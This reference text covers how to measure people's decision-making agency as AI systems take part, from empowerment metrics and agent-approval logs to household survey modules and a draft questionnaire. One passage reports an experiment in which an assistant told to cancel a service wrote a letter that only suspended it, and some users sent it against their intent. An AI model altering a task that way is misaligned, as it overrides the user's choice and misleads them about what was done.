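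Ruiz-Serra and colleagues get better results from a measure by Heitzig and Potham. For each goal on a list, researchers estimate the probability that the person would reach it if they pursued it. The researchers then raise each probability to a power greater than one, add up the results and take the logarithm. The exponent gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. With an exponent of 2, four goals with a 50% chance each add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, the same as one goal the person is sure to reach. For the switchboard, the sum is zero because every probability is zero.

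Unlike POWER, this calculation uses a model of how the actual person behaves, so someone who did not understand the remote control would score low. The objection then applies to the model and the list of goals, either of which may be wrong. If the designers of Carla's film service wrote the list, it would probably include only goals the service can meet.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose monitoring users of a deployed system through its logs, by comparing how often a session achieves the user's goal with how often it would do so by chance. This would detect a system that had stopped responding to what its users wanted, but it would miss Dev's problem because his sessions succeed. They would continue to succeed until the service failed, and then there would be no logs to examine.

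### Counting decisions

Researchers can count a person's decisions with an inventory or a diary. An inventory is a fixed list of matters, such as meals, travel and contracts, and people report which ones they settled in the past week. Because everyone answers the same list, the results are easy to compare, but the list misses anything its designers did not think of, and AI systems keep creating new matters to decide. Diaries can include decisions the researchers did not anticipate, but they take more effort, and people who write down their decisions may begin to make them more deliberately.

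Researchers can also send prompts to people's phones at random moments and ask what they are doing. *Self-control, food choices, and affective well-being in daily life* (Sleboda, Sobolev and colleagues, 2025) used this method, known as experience sampling, to study food choices. It depends little on memory, but it catches few short events. Someone who makes ten decisions of two minutes each spends 20 of about 960 waking minutes on them, so six random prompts a day would catch a decision about once every eight days. Researchers can instead ask about everything since the last prompt, but the answers then depend more on memory.

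All three methods assume that people know what counts as one decision. A dispute about food decisions shows how much this assumption matters. For nearly 20 years, journalists and health campaigns have repeated that people make more than 200 food decisions a day without noticing. The claim comes from *Mindless Eating* (Wansink and Sobal, 2007). The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The myth of 200 daily food decisions* reports that the study's 154 participants first estimated that they made an average of 14.4 decisions about food and drink a day. They then answered more detailed questions about meals, snacks and drinks, including how many decisions about when, what, how much, where and with whom they made for a typical meal. Wansink and Sobal multiplied these answers by the number of meals, snacks and drinks in a day, added the results and got 226.7. They took the difference of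 212.3 to be decisions people made mindlessly.

Claassen, Mata and Hertwig (2025), in *The (mis-)measurement of food decisions*, reject this reading. They attribute the gap to the subadditivity effect, the tendency to give higher totals when asked about the parts of something separately than when asked about the whole. Multiplying the answers by the number of meals, snacks and drinks then enlarges any excess. Someone who has nine meals, snacks and drinks in a day and answers "five" to each of the five questions gets a total of 9 × 5 × 5 = 225 decisions. Answering "six" each time would give 270.

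Wansink and Sobal's own explanation was that people asked for a total think mainly of choosing foods and forget the moments when they start or stop eating. Some of the extra decisions may therefore be real, but the study has no independent record of what participants did, so nobody can tell how many. Journals later retracted 18 of Wansink's other articles. This one has not been retracted, and the critique concerns its design, not misconduct.

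Researchers studying AI's effect on decision-making could report a nearly sixteenfold rise in people's decisions when nothing in their lives had changed, if they asked one overall question this year and a set of detailed ones in five years. The count also depends on what qualifies as one decision. If a person who used to choose 30 items in a supermarket now approves one weekly basket, they make 29 fewer decisions if each item counted as a decision, but no fewer if the whole shopping trip counted as one. Fixed wording makes the counts comparable over time, but it can't settle which way of counting is right.

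### Weighting decisions by importance

Claassen and her colleagues recommend concentrating on the decisions that bear on a person's own goals. For someone trying to lose weight, these might include the choice between pasta and salad. A simple way to apply the idea is a weighted sum:

D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

where each d is 1 if the person settled that matter and 0 if someone or something else did, and each w is its importance.

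Choosing the weights is difficult. Money at stake is objective but would make a mortgage count for far more than a friendship. How hard a decision is to reverse is a useful guide but misses small choices that add up. People's own ratings of importance fit the idea of agency best, but they can shift as circumstances change. Dev may now consider budgeting unimportant, which would erase his loss from the sum. Using his ratings from five years ago avoids this but, like any baseline fixed in the past, would hide much of Elif's gain. Researchers could calculate the sum with both old and new ratings, and interview the person if the results differ greatly.

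### From 20 options to 2,000 and from ten decisions to three

Suppose an assistant raises the number of options for a purchase from 20 to 2,000, while its user goes from making ten decisions a day to three. By the cardinality rule, the user's option set has grown a hundredfold. In bits, it has grown from 4.3 to 11.0 if every product counts as a different result, and by much less if most are near-copies. A decision diary would show a 70% fall in daily decisions. The rise in options and the fall in decisions are part of the same change, and which of them matters depends on the person.

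The seven decisions Ana no longer makes are minor ones, such as delivery times and brands of detergent. Suppose she gives each of them a weight of 1, and a total of 23 to the three she has kept, which are the spending limit, the list of companies she refuses to use, and whether to overrule the assistant. Her weighted sum then falls from 30 to 23, a drop of 23% instead of the 70% drop in the unweighted count, even though she has lost no control. Both measures fall because they count the decisions she makes, while her agency depends on the decisions she could make if she wished. If "deciding this myself" counts as one of her options on each matter, she has kept all ten decisions. She has tested that option only on the insurance, so its availability on the other matters remains a plausible assumption.

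If Ben wrote down his three approvals as decisions, his diary would look the same as Ana's. Each approval offers two options, yes and no, so it gives him up to one bit of influence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues separate this capacity from the information that a person's actual behaviour conveys. Ben's behaviour conveys none, because he says yes whatever the message contains. The distinction is helpful, but it can't show by itself that Ben used no judgement, because someone who read every message and agreed with all of them on their merits would also convey nothing. The 2,000 options are irrelevant to Ben if he would have approved any of them.

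Elif's gain does lie in her options, but it is much smaller than 2,000. When her relatives put a form in front of her, she could in practice only sign it. If she can now compare four clinics and choose any of them, she has gone from zero bits to two. The first few options make the most difference to her because they give her a choice where she had none. A diary would also have to separate signatures from decisions. On a day when she once signed ten papers, she may now make three real choices, and counting each signature as a decision would record a loss.

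Carla's case shows that the option set must be defined carefully. Foster describes Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher after her society has closed most other occupations to her, including civil engineering, which she would have preferred. If a catalogue holds 2,000 films and Carla sees ten, her option set is those ten and whatever else she could find unaided. The share of her choices that begin with such a list needs a separate measure.

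### Agents that act without approval

Software agents now provide large-scale records of people's decisions about whether to approve an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. At that time, the default settings required users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions.

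If we count only decisions, experienced users appear to have given up control. But they also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this combination as a change of method, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong, which would make experienced users more like Ana than Ben. The pattern could also arise because experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, or because the people who reach 750 sessions are the ones the product suited. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Good results alone can't show that the staff kept control, for the same reason they can't show that Dev did.

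Later figures suggest behavior more like Ben's. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a particular action, and that 25% of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips such requests. The company published these numbers to argue for replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to stress that people click without thinking. It concedes that most of the requests probably concerned safe, routine commands, in which case a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them.

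Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes for whole tasks, about 13 times the rate for single actions. At these rates, a user who received 100 permission requests and five plans would reject about two of the plans, but a simple count would still put the approval rate at about 95%. People seem to save their judgement for the choices that determine the rest, which is a good reason to weight decisions by importance.

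How far this carries over to everyday life is uncertain, because the records come from one company and mostly from programmers, who can test an agent's work and often undo it. Ben can't undo an insurance contract so easily. The software agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models appear to have some human involvement in 73% of their actions, and only 0.8% of the actions seem irreversible. However, Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions and could not see what happened outside its systems.

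The approval data are also about to become harder to interpret. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, except for users who had already chosen a different setting. The share of actions taken without human approval will now rise even if no user has changed their mind. Some users will have chosen the automated check, as Ana did, and others will never have noticed it. Researchers could begin to tell these two groups apart if the logs recorded who had chosen the setting and who had ever switched it off.

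## Survey questions on who decides

Diaries and usage logs record decisions one at a time. Researchers can also ask people who usually makes them. They have done so in developing countries for decades, mainly to learn how much say married women have at home. These surveys concern husbands and mothers-in-law rather than software, but tests on tens of thousands of couples have made the strengths and faults of the question unusually clear.

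### The household decision module

The best-known version comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme of nationally representative household surveys that began in 1984 and has reached over 90 countries. Chhabra and Hurtado (2020), in *Measurement Brief*, quote the wording from Uganda in 2016. Interviewers asked women, "Who usually makes decisions about health care for yourself?" and then asked the same about "making major household purchases" and "visits to your family or relatives". A woman could answer that she decided, her husband or partner did, they decided jointly, or someone else did.

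In a similar survey archived by APHRC, an African research centre for population and health, interviewers are instructed to record the woman as the decision-maker only if she says that she alone mainly decides. A woman who talks things over with her husband and nearly always gets her way may therefore be recorded as deciding "jointly", and so may a woman whose husband mentions a purchase just before making it.

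Analysts score the answers by counting the matters in which a woman takes part, alone or jointly. The headline figure in the DHS Program's *Indicators of Women's Empowerment* is the percentage of married women aged 15 to 49 who take part in all three. A woman who decides about her own health care, agrees large purchases with her husband and leaves it to him whether she visits her parents scores two, so she is not counted among them. A woman who answers "jointly" three times is counted, even though she decides nothing alone. According to the DHS Program's *Participation in Decision Making*, analysts treat a missing answer as if someone else decides, which lowers the score.

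The wording also varies between countries. In Peru in 2014, interviewers asked who had "the last say at home" and added a question about what to cook. Having the last say is different from usually deciding, because a husband may leave the shopping to his wife but still be able to overrule her.

### Input, and the chance to take part

The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index goes into more detail. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), the US Agency for International Development and a research group at Oxford introduced it in 2012, and IFPRI and the Oxford group have since been adapting it, with thirteen development projects, to measure what such projects achieve. In IFPRI's *Project-Level Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index Pilot Version* (2022), interviewers work through ten matters one at a time, from grain and poultry to wages and everyday purchases. For an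 activity such as raising cattle, they ask:

1. whether the person took part in it during the past 12 months (if not, they move on);
2. who normally makes the decisions, naming up to three household members;
3. how much input the person had, from "little to no input" to input into most or all decisions;
4. how far the person feels able to take part in the decisions "if you want(ed) to", on four steps from "not at all" to "to a high extent";
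5. how far the person can get the information they consider important for an informed decision.

Interviewers see husband and wife separately, in private if they can, and have instructions not to make the two sets of answers match.

The conditional question ("if you want(ed) to") and the follow-up item on Ibrahim and Alkire's shortlist both come closer to measuring freedom than the question of who decides. Suppose two women both report that their husbands decide about the cattle and that they have little input. One finds cattle dull and could join in whenever she chose, while the other has given up because her husband ignores her. Both women get the same score on the questions about who decides and about input, but the conditional question separates them because it concerns what would happen if they wanted something different.

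The conditional question still does not fully measure effective choice. A woman may be able to join every discussion about the cattle and never change a decision, and she is reporting a feeling about a situation that may not have arisen for years. Interviewers also skip the question if a woman names only herself as the decision-maker, so they never learn whether she wanted that role or had nobody to share it with.

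The question about information is less well known, but it matters for someone like Elif. When she could not read official letters, she might have answered that she could join any family decision she liked, since nobody kept her out. But she would have rated her access to information low, and rated it higher once she had the translation system.

### How the scoring changes the ranking

*Measuring women's decisionmaking* (Peterman, Schwab and colleagues, 2021) tests how much it matters how a score is built, using surveys from trials of cash and food aid in Ecuador, Uganda and Yemen. Interviewers asked women about up to nine matters, including children's schooling, food purchases, family planning and borrowing, and who usually had the final say on each. In some places they also asked who decided after a disagreement, and who would decide in an ideal situation. EMERGE, an online collection of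 survey measures on gender, lists four scores that researchers can build from these answers by counting the matters a woman decides alone, those she decides alone or jointly, those she decides alone after a disagreement, or those where the person who decides is the one she thinks should.

According to a World Bank blog post on an earlier version of the paper, women in Ecuador decided an average of 4.5 of the nine matters alone, and 7.5 alone or jointly. In Uganda the averages were about 2.5 and 4 out of six, and in Yemen about 2.5 and 3. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so a woman near the top on one score could easily be in the middle on the other.

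The choice of score can therefore determine whether a programme seems to work. In Uganda, cash payments raised by about 0.5 the number of matters that women decided alone or jointly, but did not significantly raise the number they decided alone. In Ecuador, the aid did not significantly change who decided, although a separate study found that it reduced violence by partners.

In an experiment in Uganda, interviewers were randomly assigned to introduce the questions with a remark that many women controlled such decisions, a negative remark, or no remark. The answers did not differ significantly. This suggests that the introduction has little effect on answers, but the experiment didn't test the questions themselves. Peterman and colleagues advise against judging a programme's effect on empowerment by these indicators alone.

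### Husbands and wives disagree

If the DHS question about who decides on large purchases measured a fact about a household, husband and wife should give the same answer. *Taking Power* (Annan, Donald and colleagues, 2019) compared the separate answers of 71,274 couples in 23 African countries. The table shows the share of couples who gave each combination of answers, averaged across countries.

| | Wife: husband decides | Wife: jointly | Wife: she decides |
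|---|---|---|---|
| **Husband: he decides** | 24.5% | 15.8% | 3.4% |
| **Husband: jointly** | 13.6% | 26.4% | 5.0% |
| **Husband: wife decides** | 4.5% | 5.1% | 1.6% |

The couples who agree are on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The other 47.5% disagree, almost equally in both directions. In about 24% of couples the wife says she has a larger part in the decision than her husband says she has, and in about 23% she says she has a smaller one. The disagreement therefore barely shows in the totals, where 43% of wives and 44% of husbands answer that the husband decides.

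Spouses agreed in 52.5% of couples, only modestly more than the 41% or so expected if husbands and wives had answered independently in the same proportions. The totals alone make it look as if they mostly agreed. The averages also hide differences between countries, since the spouses' answers differed significantly in 21 of the 23. This is a serious weakness in a measure of individual agency, because how a particular woman is classified depends heavily on which spouse the interviewer asks.

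Some of the disagreement between spouses may be error. They can have different purchases in mind when they hear "major", and one may not know what the other has decided. *Farm Decision Making and Gender*, a randomised experiment in Ecuador, found that men claimed sole responsibility more often than women did, and that answers diverged less when interviewers spoke to both spouses.

Annan and colleagues argue that disagreement between spouses is also informative. They describe a wife as "taking power" if she claims more say than her husband reports, and as being "given" it if he reports her having more say than she claims. Compared with daughters of couples who agree that the husband decides, girls were 4.7 percentage points less likely to be stunted (too short for their age) if their mother took power, and 2.3 points less likely if she was given it. Women who took power also reported more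 emotional violence. The study compares households at one time, so it can't show that claiming power caused these differences. A confident woman, for example, may both claim more say and insist on better care for her daughter.

Another result raises doubts about self-reports. Women who said they earned more than their husbands were 27 percentage points more likely to name themselves, not their husbands, as the main decision-maker. But the link with earnings disappeared when Annan and colleagues counted only couples in which both spouses agreed that the wife had a say. Either husbands fail to acknowledge the influence that earnings give their wives, or some wives overstate both their earnings and their influence.

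### Five questions chosen from 63

Comparing spouses' answers does not show which spouse is right. Jayachandran, Biradavolu and Cooper (2023), in *Using machine learning and qualitative interviews to design a five-question survey module*, used open-ended interviews as a better benchmark. Surveyors put 63 fixed questions about agency to 443 married women with young children in 21 villages in Haryana, north India. Trained interviewers separately talked with 209 of these women for about 45 minutes each, covering schooling, health care, fertility, spending, work and freedom of movement.

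They then scored each woman from 1 to 4 in each area and averaged the scores. On movement, for example, a woman who always needed permission and company to leave the house scored 1. A woman with the same restrictions who objected to them or tried to resist scored 2. A woman who could go anywhere alone scored 4.

To find the fixed questions that best predicted the interview scores, Jayachandran and colleagues used LASSO, a statistical method that discards predictors that add little. They ran it 1,000 times on random halves of the sample and kept the five questions it selected most often. These ask, in substance:

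- whether the household listens to her opinion when it buys something expensive, such as a bicycle or a cow;
- whether she needs permission to buy clothes for herself;
- whether she may buy things in the market without asking her husband;
- whether she may visit women in other neighbourhoods;
- whom she consults about her children's health care.

The average of the five answers correlated at 0.54 with the interview scores. Averaging all 63 did worse, at 0.46, because many of the questions were weak predictors. Five questions picked at random typically reached 0.25.

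None of the five questions is directly about who decides. Two alternative algorithms put a question of that type, about paying school fees for the wife's relatives, in the top five, but the preferred algorithm did not. Three of the five are about permission, so they resemble the conditional question in the agriculture index. The general questions did badly, including a ten-step ladder of power like the one Alkire criticised.

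A correlation of 0.54 means that the index accounts for about 29% of the variation in the interview scores, which makes it useful for comparing groups but poor for judging one woman's agency. The interviews also involved judgement. Jayachandran and colleagues chose the questions once using only one interviewer's conversations and again using only the other's, and the two resulting indices had a correlation of 0.52. The module is also partly specific to its setting, since women elsewhere may never need permission to visit a neighbour.

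Jayachandran and colleagues also tried to measure agency by observing behaviour. In a game with real money, each woman chose between 300 rupees for herself and various amounts for her husband. In theory, a woman with little control over her husband's money should accept a smaller total to have some of her own. Some did, but other women with little power always chose to give him the money, because they considered money men's business or feared his anger if he found out they had chosen otherwise. Because low agency could lead to either choice, the researchers abandoned the game as a measure.

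### Criticisms and repairs

A common complaint is that the standard question is vague and has no time frame. *Is it time to rethink how we measure women's household decision-making power*, from J-PAL, a network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes a comparison in Bangladesh. Researchers asked women the standard question about their own health care, then asked about concrete situations, such as a child falling ill while the husband is out. By the standard question, 16% of women had a say, but nearly a quarter of those women could not take a sick child to the doctor until their husbands came home. Of the women who appeared to have no say, over half could take the child on their own and buy medicine for themselves.

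If the concrete answers are right, the standard question misclassified at least 45 of every 100 women. That figure probably overstates the error, because a mother may handle emergencies alone and still have little influence over her own treatment. Specific questions also have faults. Asking whether a woman can buy headache tablets is revealing in Bangladesh but nearly useless in the United States. J-PAL also cites research in which small business owners reported their profits more accurately when asked for the total than when asked for detailed revenues and expenses. The agriculture index falls between general and specific questions by asking about named activities within the past year.

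Another complaint is that "jointly" covers anything from equal partnership to a husband's courtesy. Splitting the category did not solve this in a 2023 survey in Turkana, Kenya, held by APHRC. Respondents could answer that they asked others but almost always had the final say, that a man asked their opinion and then decided, or that he only informed them. Of 1,085 respondents, 501 chose plain "jointly" and only eight chose any of the finer answers. They may have found these distinctions unnatural, or interviewers may not have read out the whole list.

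A separate follow-up question may work better. According to EMERGE, interviewers in recent DHS surveys first ask women who decides about contraception. If a woman says she and her husband decide jointly, the interviewer then asks whether her opinion is more, equally or less important than his.

MAGNET's *Unpacking Joint Decision-making* (2023), a survey module tested in India and Uganda, uses vignettes, or short descriptions of invented couples. People place their own household on a five-step ladder between the two spouses, then do the same for couples such as Peter and Maria. Peter makes large purchases from their shared savings without consulting Maria about whether to buy, but asks her about the brand, the highest price and where to keep the item. Everyone hears the same description, so differences in where they place the couple show how differently they use the ladder. If two women place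 their own homes on the middle step, but one also puts Peter and Maria there while the other puts them on the husband's step, the woman who sees Peter's arrangement as equal may well have less say at home. This method corrects the comparison between people but still relies on each woman describing her own household accurately.

The criticism hardest to address by rewording the questions is that deciding alone need not be a sign of power. Chhabra and Hurtado note that someone with more power can leave decisions to others, and they recommend asking whether a person chose not to be involved. They also repeat the economist Naila Kabeer's warning that some decisions affect a woman's life more than others. A wife who alone decides what to cook may just be responsible for that chore. A count of sole decisions would rank her above a wife who leaves the cooking to someone else and has an equal say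 in where the family lives.

### What the answers can establish

After about two decades of research, the case for asking people who decides is strongest for large groups. Women's answers correlate with owning land, working off the farm and other signs of status, and the same question has produced comparable figures in many countries. One general answer is weak evidence about a single person, so researchers do better to ask several concrete questions about what the person may do, ask whether they could take part in the decision, and, where possible, get the other party's answer.

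There is much less evidence about change. Several researchers at a 2017 meeting that J-PAL helped to organise had rarely seen these indicators change significantly in any trial, perhaps because the programmes didn't affect household decisions or because change takes longer than a trial. Jayachandran and colleagues designed their module to measure a woman's current level of agency, and suggest that other questions might be better for detecting change. Peterman and colleagues' survey asked whether a woman's decision-making power had risen, fallen or stayed the same over the past year. That question is quick to ask, but the answer depends on her remembering how things were.

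The standard questions also leave out who raised the matter. Chhabra and Hurtado cite research in Peru suggesting that husbands more often propose, while wives are left to accept or refuse. A wife who agrees to every purchase her husband suggests can accurately answer "jointly" each time, and she would give the same answer if she had suggested half of them herself. Adding an AI system to the list of possible decision-makers would therefore not by itself show who had raised the matter.

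## Asking who decides when an AI system takes part

Suppose interviewers ask the five people the household question, adding "an AI system" to the possible answers "me", "both of us jointly" and "someone else". They ask Ana and Ben about their last contract renewal, Dev about his last tax payment, Carla about the last film she watched and Elif about her last clinic appointment. Ana would answer "an AI system" because her assistant renewed the contract without asking her, and Dev would give the same answer. Ben pressed the button, so he would answer "me" or "jointly". Carla and Elif picked for themselves and would answer "me".

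If researchers score the answers as household surveys do, by counting the matters in which a person takes part, Ben, Carla and Elif are classed as in control and Ana and Dev are not. This classification is wrong for Ana, Ben and Carla. The question asks for one decider, but a system can notice that a contract is about to expire, list replacements and make the payment, while the person only picks one.

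The system may also do something other than what the person chose. In an experiment with 360 participants, *When History Overrides Intent* tested what happens when an assistant is told to cancel something but writes a letter that only suspends it. Of the participants who got the altered letter, 75.0% sent it. Most of them may have decided that suspension was acceptable, but 11 reported afterwards that they had still meant to cancel. If asked who decided, those 11 could accurately have said that they did, even though the letter they sent did not do what they intended.

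### What existing surveys have asked

The closest thing to a "who decides" answer list for AI comes from a Swiss survey. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,500 people in early 2022 and about as many in summer 2023 how best to make seven kinds of decision, such as granting a loan or choosing whom to interview for a job. Respondents could choose AI alone, AI with a human who checks and intervenes, a human with AI advice, or a human alone. Averaged over the seven decisions, support for a human alone rose from 18% in 2022 to 26% in 2023. No more than 2% chose "I don't know", so people can answer a list of this kind.

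Baumann and colleagues' list separates advising from deciding, which the household question does not. But they asked what people would prefer, and mostly about decisions that banks, employers and hospitals make about people. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* has the same limits. In that survey, 34% of Americans said they would allow AI to assist with hiring as long as it did not make the final decision.

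For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Between April and July 2026, they showed each person nine everyday tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, including travel, personal finance and health. For each task, they asked whether the person had done it before, whether they had used AI for it, and how much of it they would want an AI system to do, from "none" to "the entire amount". Separate questions covered how far the AI should take the lead and how much the two should work together. The researchers conclude that delegation combines execution, collaboration, leadership and authority, and is not a single quantity.

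People also described in their own words how the system should do the task. In about 48% of the usable answers, they asked it to do the work itself, and in 66% they asked for help or joint work (an answer could count as both). Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly included a right to review, approve or overrule. Perhaps few people care about checking, or perhaps most take it for granted and don't mention it. An open question can't show which is true, so a survey needs a direct question about reviewing.

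*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose separately, for each of six tasks, which AI adviser they would consult and which they would allow to act for them. They could answer "none of them" to both. For replies to friends' messages, they could write the text themselves or have an adviser draft it. These are choices rather than opinions, but the situations were invented.

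A Morning Consult poll asked about real behaviour within a fixed period. According to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), one in four adults said they had acted on an AI answer in the past seven days without checking it elsewhere, as did 58% of those who use AI several times a day. Heavy users have many more answers to act on, so the difference does not show that they are less careful. Daily users were more likely to report that they always check, at 34% compared with 15% of all adults, many of whom never use a chatbot. Asking about one particular decision avoids the problem of unequal use, because everyone then reports on one occasion.

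### Developers who draw the line task by task

The best evidence that people can describe the role of AI separately for each task comes from software developers. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, emailed a survey to 8,000 developers at Microsoft and received 1,193 responses. For each kind of work, they asked where developers wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. They then sorted the written answers onto a scale of five levels:

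1. AI has no part in the task.
2. AI suggests, and the developer decides and does the work.
3. AI does the work, but it takes effect only when the developer approves.
4. AI decides and acts unless the developer stops it.
5. AI decides and acts alone.

In 74% of the answers, the highest level a developer accepted was 3 or below. The median answer was level 3 for coding, testing and infrastructure, and level 2 for design, mentoring and communication. Many developers who were happy for AI to write tests did not want it involved in training new colleagues. Developers also differed consistently from one another. The type of task and the developers' attitudes and experience explained about 7% of the variation in accepted levels, but the figure rose to 49% once the analysis also included each developer's personal tendency towards more or less autonomy. An average for each task would therefore miss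 most of the differences between developers.

The evidence is weaker than the number of responses suggests. Choudhuri and colleagues analysed responses from only 448 developers. They removed 333 responses that were incomplete, careless or from people with no experience of AI. They then removed 412 of the remaining 860, almost half, because the written answers had no usable content, such as "n/a". People can answer task by task if they are willing to write a few sentences, but many are not, so a module for the general public needs ready-made answers to choose from. The survey also covers wishes about the future, at a company that encourages the use of AI.

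Choudhuri and colleagues considered scales that rate the stages of a task separately, but chose a single scale because it makes very different tasks comparable. That is useful, but a single scale can hide differences in agency. Ben, who approves every step his assistant proposes, is rated level 3, the same as a colleague who reads every line before approving. The scale also doesn't record who raised the matter.

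### A draft module

The module below is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has used it in a survey. The interviewer first draws one kind of event at random: a purchase or booking, a contract or bill, a message or application, or something watched or read. The respondent then names the most recent event of that kind in the past seven days, and every question is about that event.

| | Question | Answers |
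|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who or what first brought this up? | A |
| 2 | Who or what put together the options? | A |
| 3 | Who or what settled on this one? | A |
| 4 | Who or what carried it out, for example by paying, sending or signing? | A |
| 5 | Who or what has checked how it turned out? | A |
| 6 | Before it went ahead, did you look at any alternatives? | No / Only ones that I was shown / Ones I found myself |
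| 7 | If you had wanted something different, could you have had it? | Yes, easily / Yes, with effort / No / Not sure |
| 8 | If you wanted to undo or change it now, could you? | Yes, by myself / Only with help from a person / Only with help from an app or device / No / Not sure |

*Answers A (choose all that apply): me / another person / an app, website or device / nobody / not sure.*

The interviewer opens by asking for an event because people like Dev may not have made any decision in the past week, even though many things were done in their names. The answers mention apps, websites and devices instead of AI because respondents can usually tell that an app was involved, but often don't know how it works. The interviewer notes which app it was, and the researchers later work out whether it used AI.

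The question about alternatives fills a gap left by the others. *The social consequences of AI delegation* uses "AI delegation" more narrowly than usual, to mean adopting an AI recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. By that definition, Ben delegates every time he presses "approve", yet he can accurately claim to have settled the matter. His answer to question 3 would therefore not show that he had delegated, but his answers to questions 5 and 6, "nobody" and "no", would.

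An app did everything for Ana up to carrying out the decision, but she has checked the result and could change it herself. Dev gives the same first four answers but, if he knows his own position, differs on question 8 because he needs the app's help to change the result. Carla chose the film herself, but only from what she was shown. Elif found some clinics herself but, like Dev, needs the app to change anything, so their answers to question 8 look alike. Only Elif's or Dev's earlier answers would show which of them had gained and which had lost.

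Counting the stages at which a person answers "me" would lose most of this detail. Ana and Ben would each score one, she for checking and he for settling. Researchers should therefore report the pattern of answers and collect several events from each person, because one film or one bill can be unusual.

### Testing the questions

The researcher first interviews a small number of people, reading out each item, letting them answer, and then asking what they had in mind. "Carried it out" is likely to cause trouble, because a person who presses "pay" may think that they paid or that the app did. "First brought this up" is worse, because if a phone shows an advertisement for walking boots to someone who has been meaning to buy some for months, both "me" and "an app" are defensible answers. The researcher rewrites the items until people who describe the same event choose the same answers. Choudhuri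 and colleagues did this in pilot rounds with 40 developers and left those responses out of their results.

Invented cases, like MAGNET's vignettes about couples, can test the same thing on a larger scale. Interviewers can describe a man who approves an insurance renewal in an app within two seconds, then ask who decided to renew. If half the respondents say "he did" and half say "the app", they will also mean different things when they answer "me" about their own decisions.

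The next step is to randomly assign half of the sample to see "an app, website or device" in the list of answers and the other half to see "an AI system". Because the assignment is random, any difference beyond sampling error comes from the wording. The same design can test whether an introduction changes the answers. Baumann and colleagues began with a definition of AI and a list of examples including Siri and Amazon's recommendations, which may have reminded people of uses they would otherwise have forgotten.

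Such tests of question wording matter more when a survey runs for years. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) found that 49% of US adults answered yes when asked "Do you ever use" an AI chatbot. In 2024, 33% answered yes to "Have you ever used" one. More people can say yes to the older question, so the new wording alone should have lowered the figure, and the growth looks real. Its size is uncertain because nobody put both wordings to similar people at the same time.

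Researchers also need a second account of what happened. In household surveys, the other spouse provides one. Interviewing an AI system would not serve the same purpose, because a language model asked who decided would produce a plausible answer whatever had happened. Researchers can instead use the device's log, which can show when a notification appeared, which options were on the screen, how long the person looked at them and what the app then did. For questions 1 to 4, they can compare these records with the person's answers, event by event.

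*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) includes a small version of this comparison among people who fill in surveys online. Researchers asked participants whether they had used a language model to help with the survey, and separately checked for signs of copying and pasting. On Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 38.8% said they had used one, and 89.5% of those had already triggered the copy-and-paste check. The rest may have used a model in another way, or clicked "yes" without reading the question. On Prolific, a rival platform, no participants said they had used a model.

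Logs also miss conversations with friends and ideas that came up in the shower, so they overstate how often the device raised a matter first. The company that made the device decides what to record. The people who agree to share their logs are probably not typical, since some may agree without reading the consent form while more careful people refuse.

### AI that people do not notice

All of this assumes that people can report an AI system's part in their decisions, and often they can't. In late 2024 Gallup asked nearly 4,000 US adults whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days, and 36% said they had. Semafor's *Most people don’t know AI is backing their everyday apps* reports that the survey also asked which products people had used, including Siri, Google Maps and Instagram. Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) reports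 that an estimated 99% had used at least one, so most users did not recognise that they were using AI.

The gap depends heavily on what counts as an AI-enabled product. Someone who looks up a street on Google Maps has not had a decision made for them, and may reasonably think of it as a map. But a narrower definition would not close the gap completely, because software often composes a list or sets a default without any label. Some surveys also miss people who use AI without knowing it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans but did not ask the 163 who were unfamiliar with generative AI about their use of it, so it could not identify any unaware users among them.

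Pew Research Center handles this better for household devices. Interviewers ask whether people own a thermostat, explain that some thermostats use AI to learn heating patterns, name an example, and then ask whether theirs does. Even so, 4% of owners were not sure. Ten percent of adults were not sure whether they read AI summaries at the top of search results.

This kind of error would matter less if it stayed the same from year to year, because the measured trend would still go in the right direction. But systems may become harder to notice as they take over more decisions. Suppose AI systems settle 40% of the decisions in a population. People notice half of these, and they wrongly report an AI system for 5% of the decisions that AI systems didn't settle. Some years later, AI systems settle 60% of decisions, but people notice only 30% of these.

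| | True share | Share noticed | Wrongly reported | What the survey shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 40% | 50% | 5% | 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 23% |
| Second survey | 60% | 30% | 5% | 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 20% |

The true share has risen by half, but the survey shows a small fall. Individual answers have also become less reliable. In the second survey, 80% of answers report no AI system. In 42 of those 80 percentage points, an AI system settled the matter without the person noticing. More than half of the people who report no AI system are therefore wrong, compared with about a quarter in the first survey.

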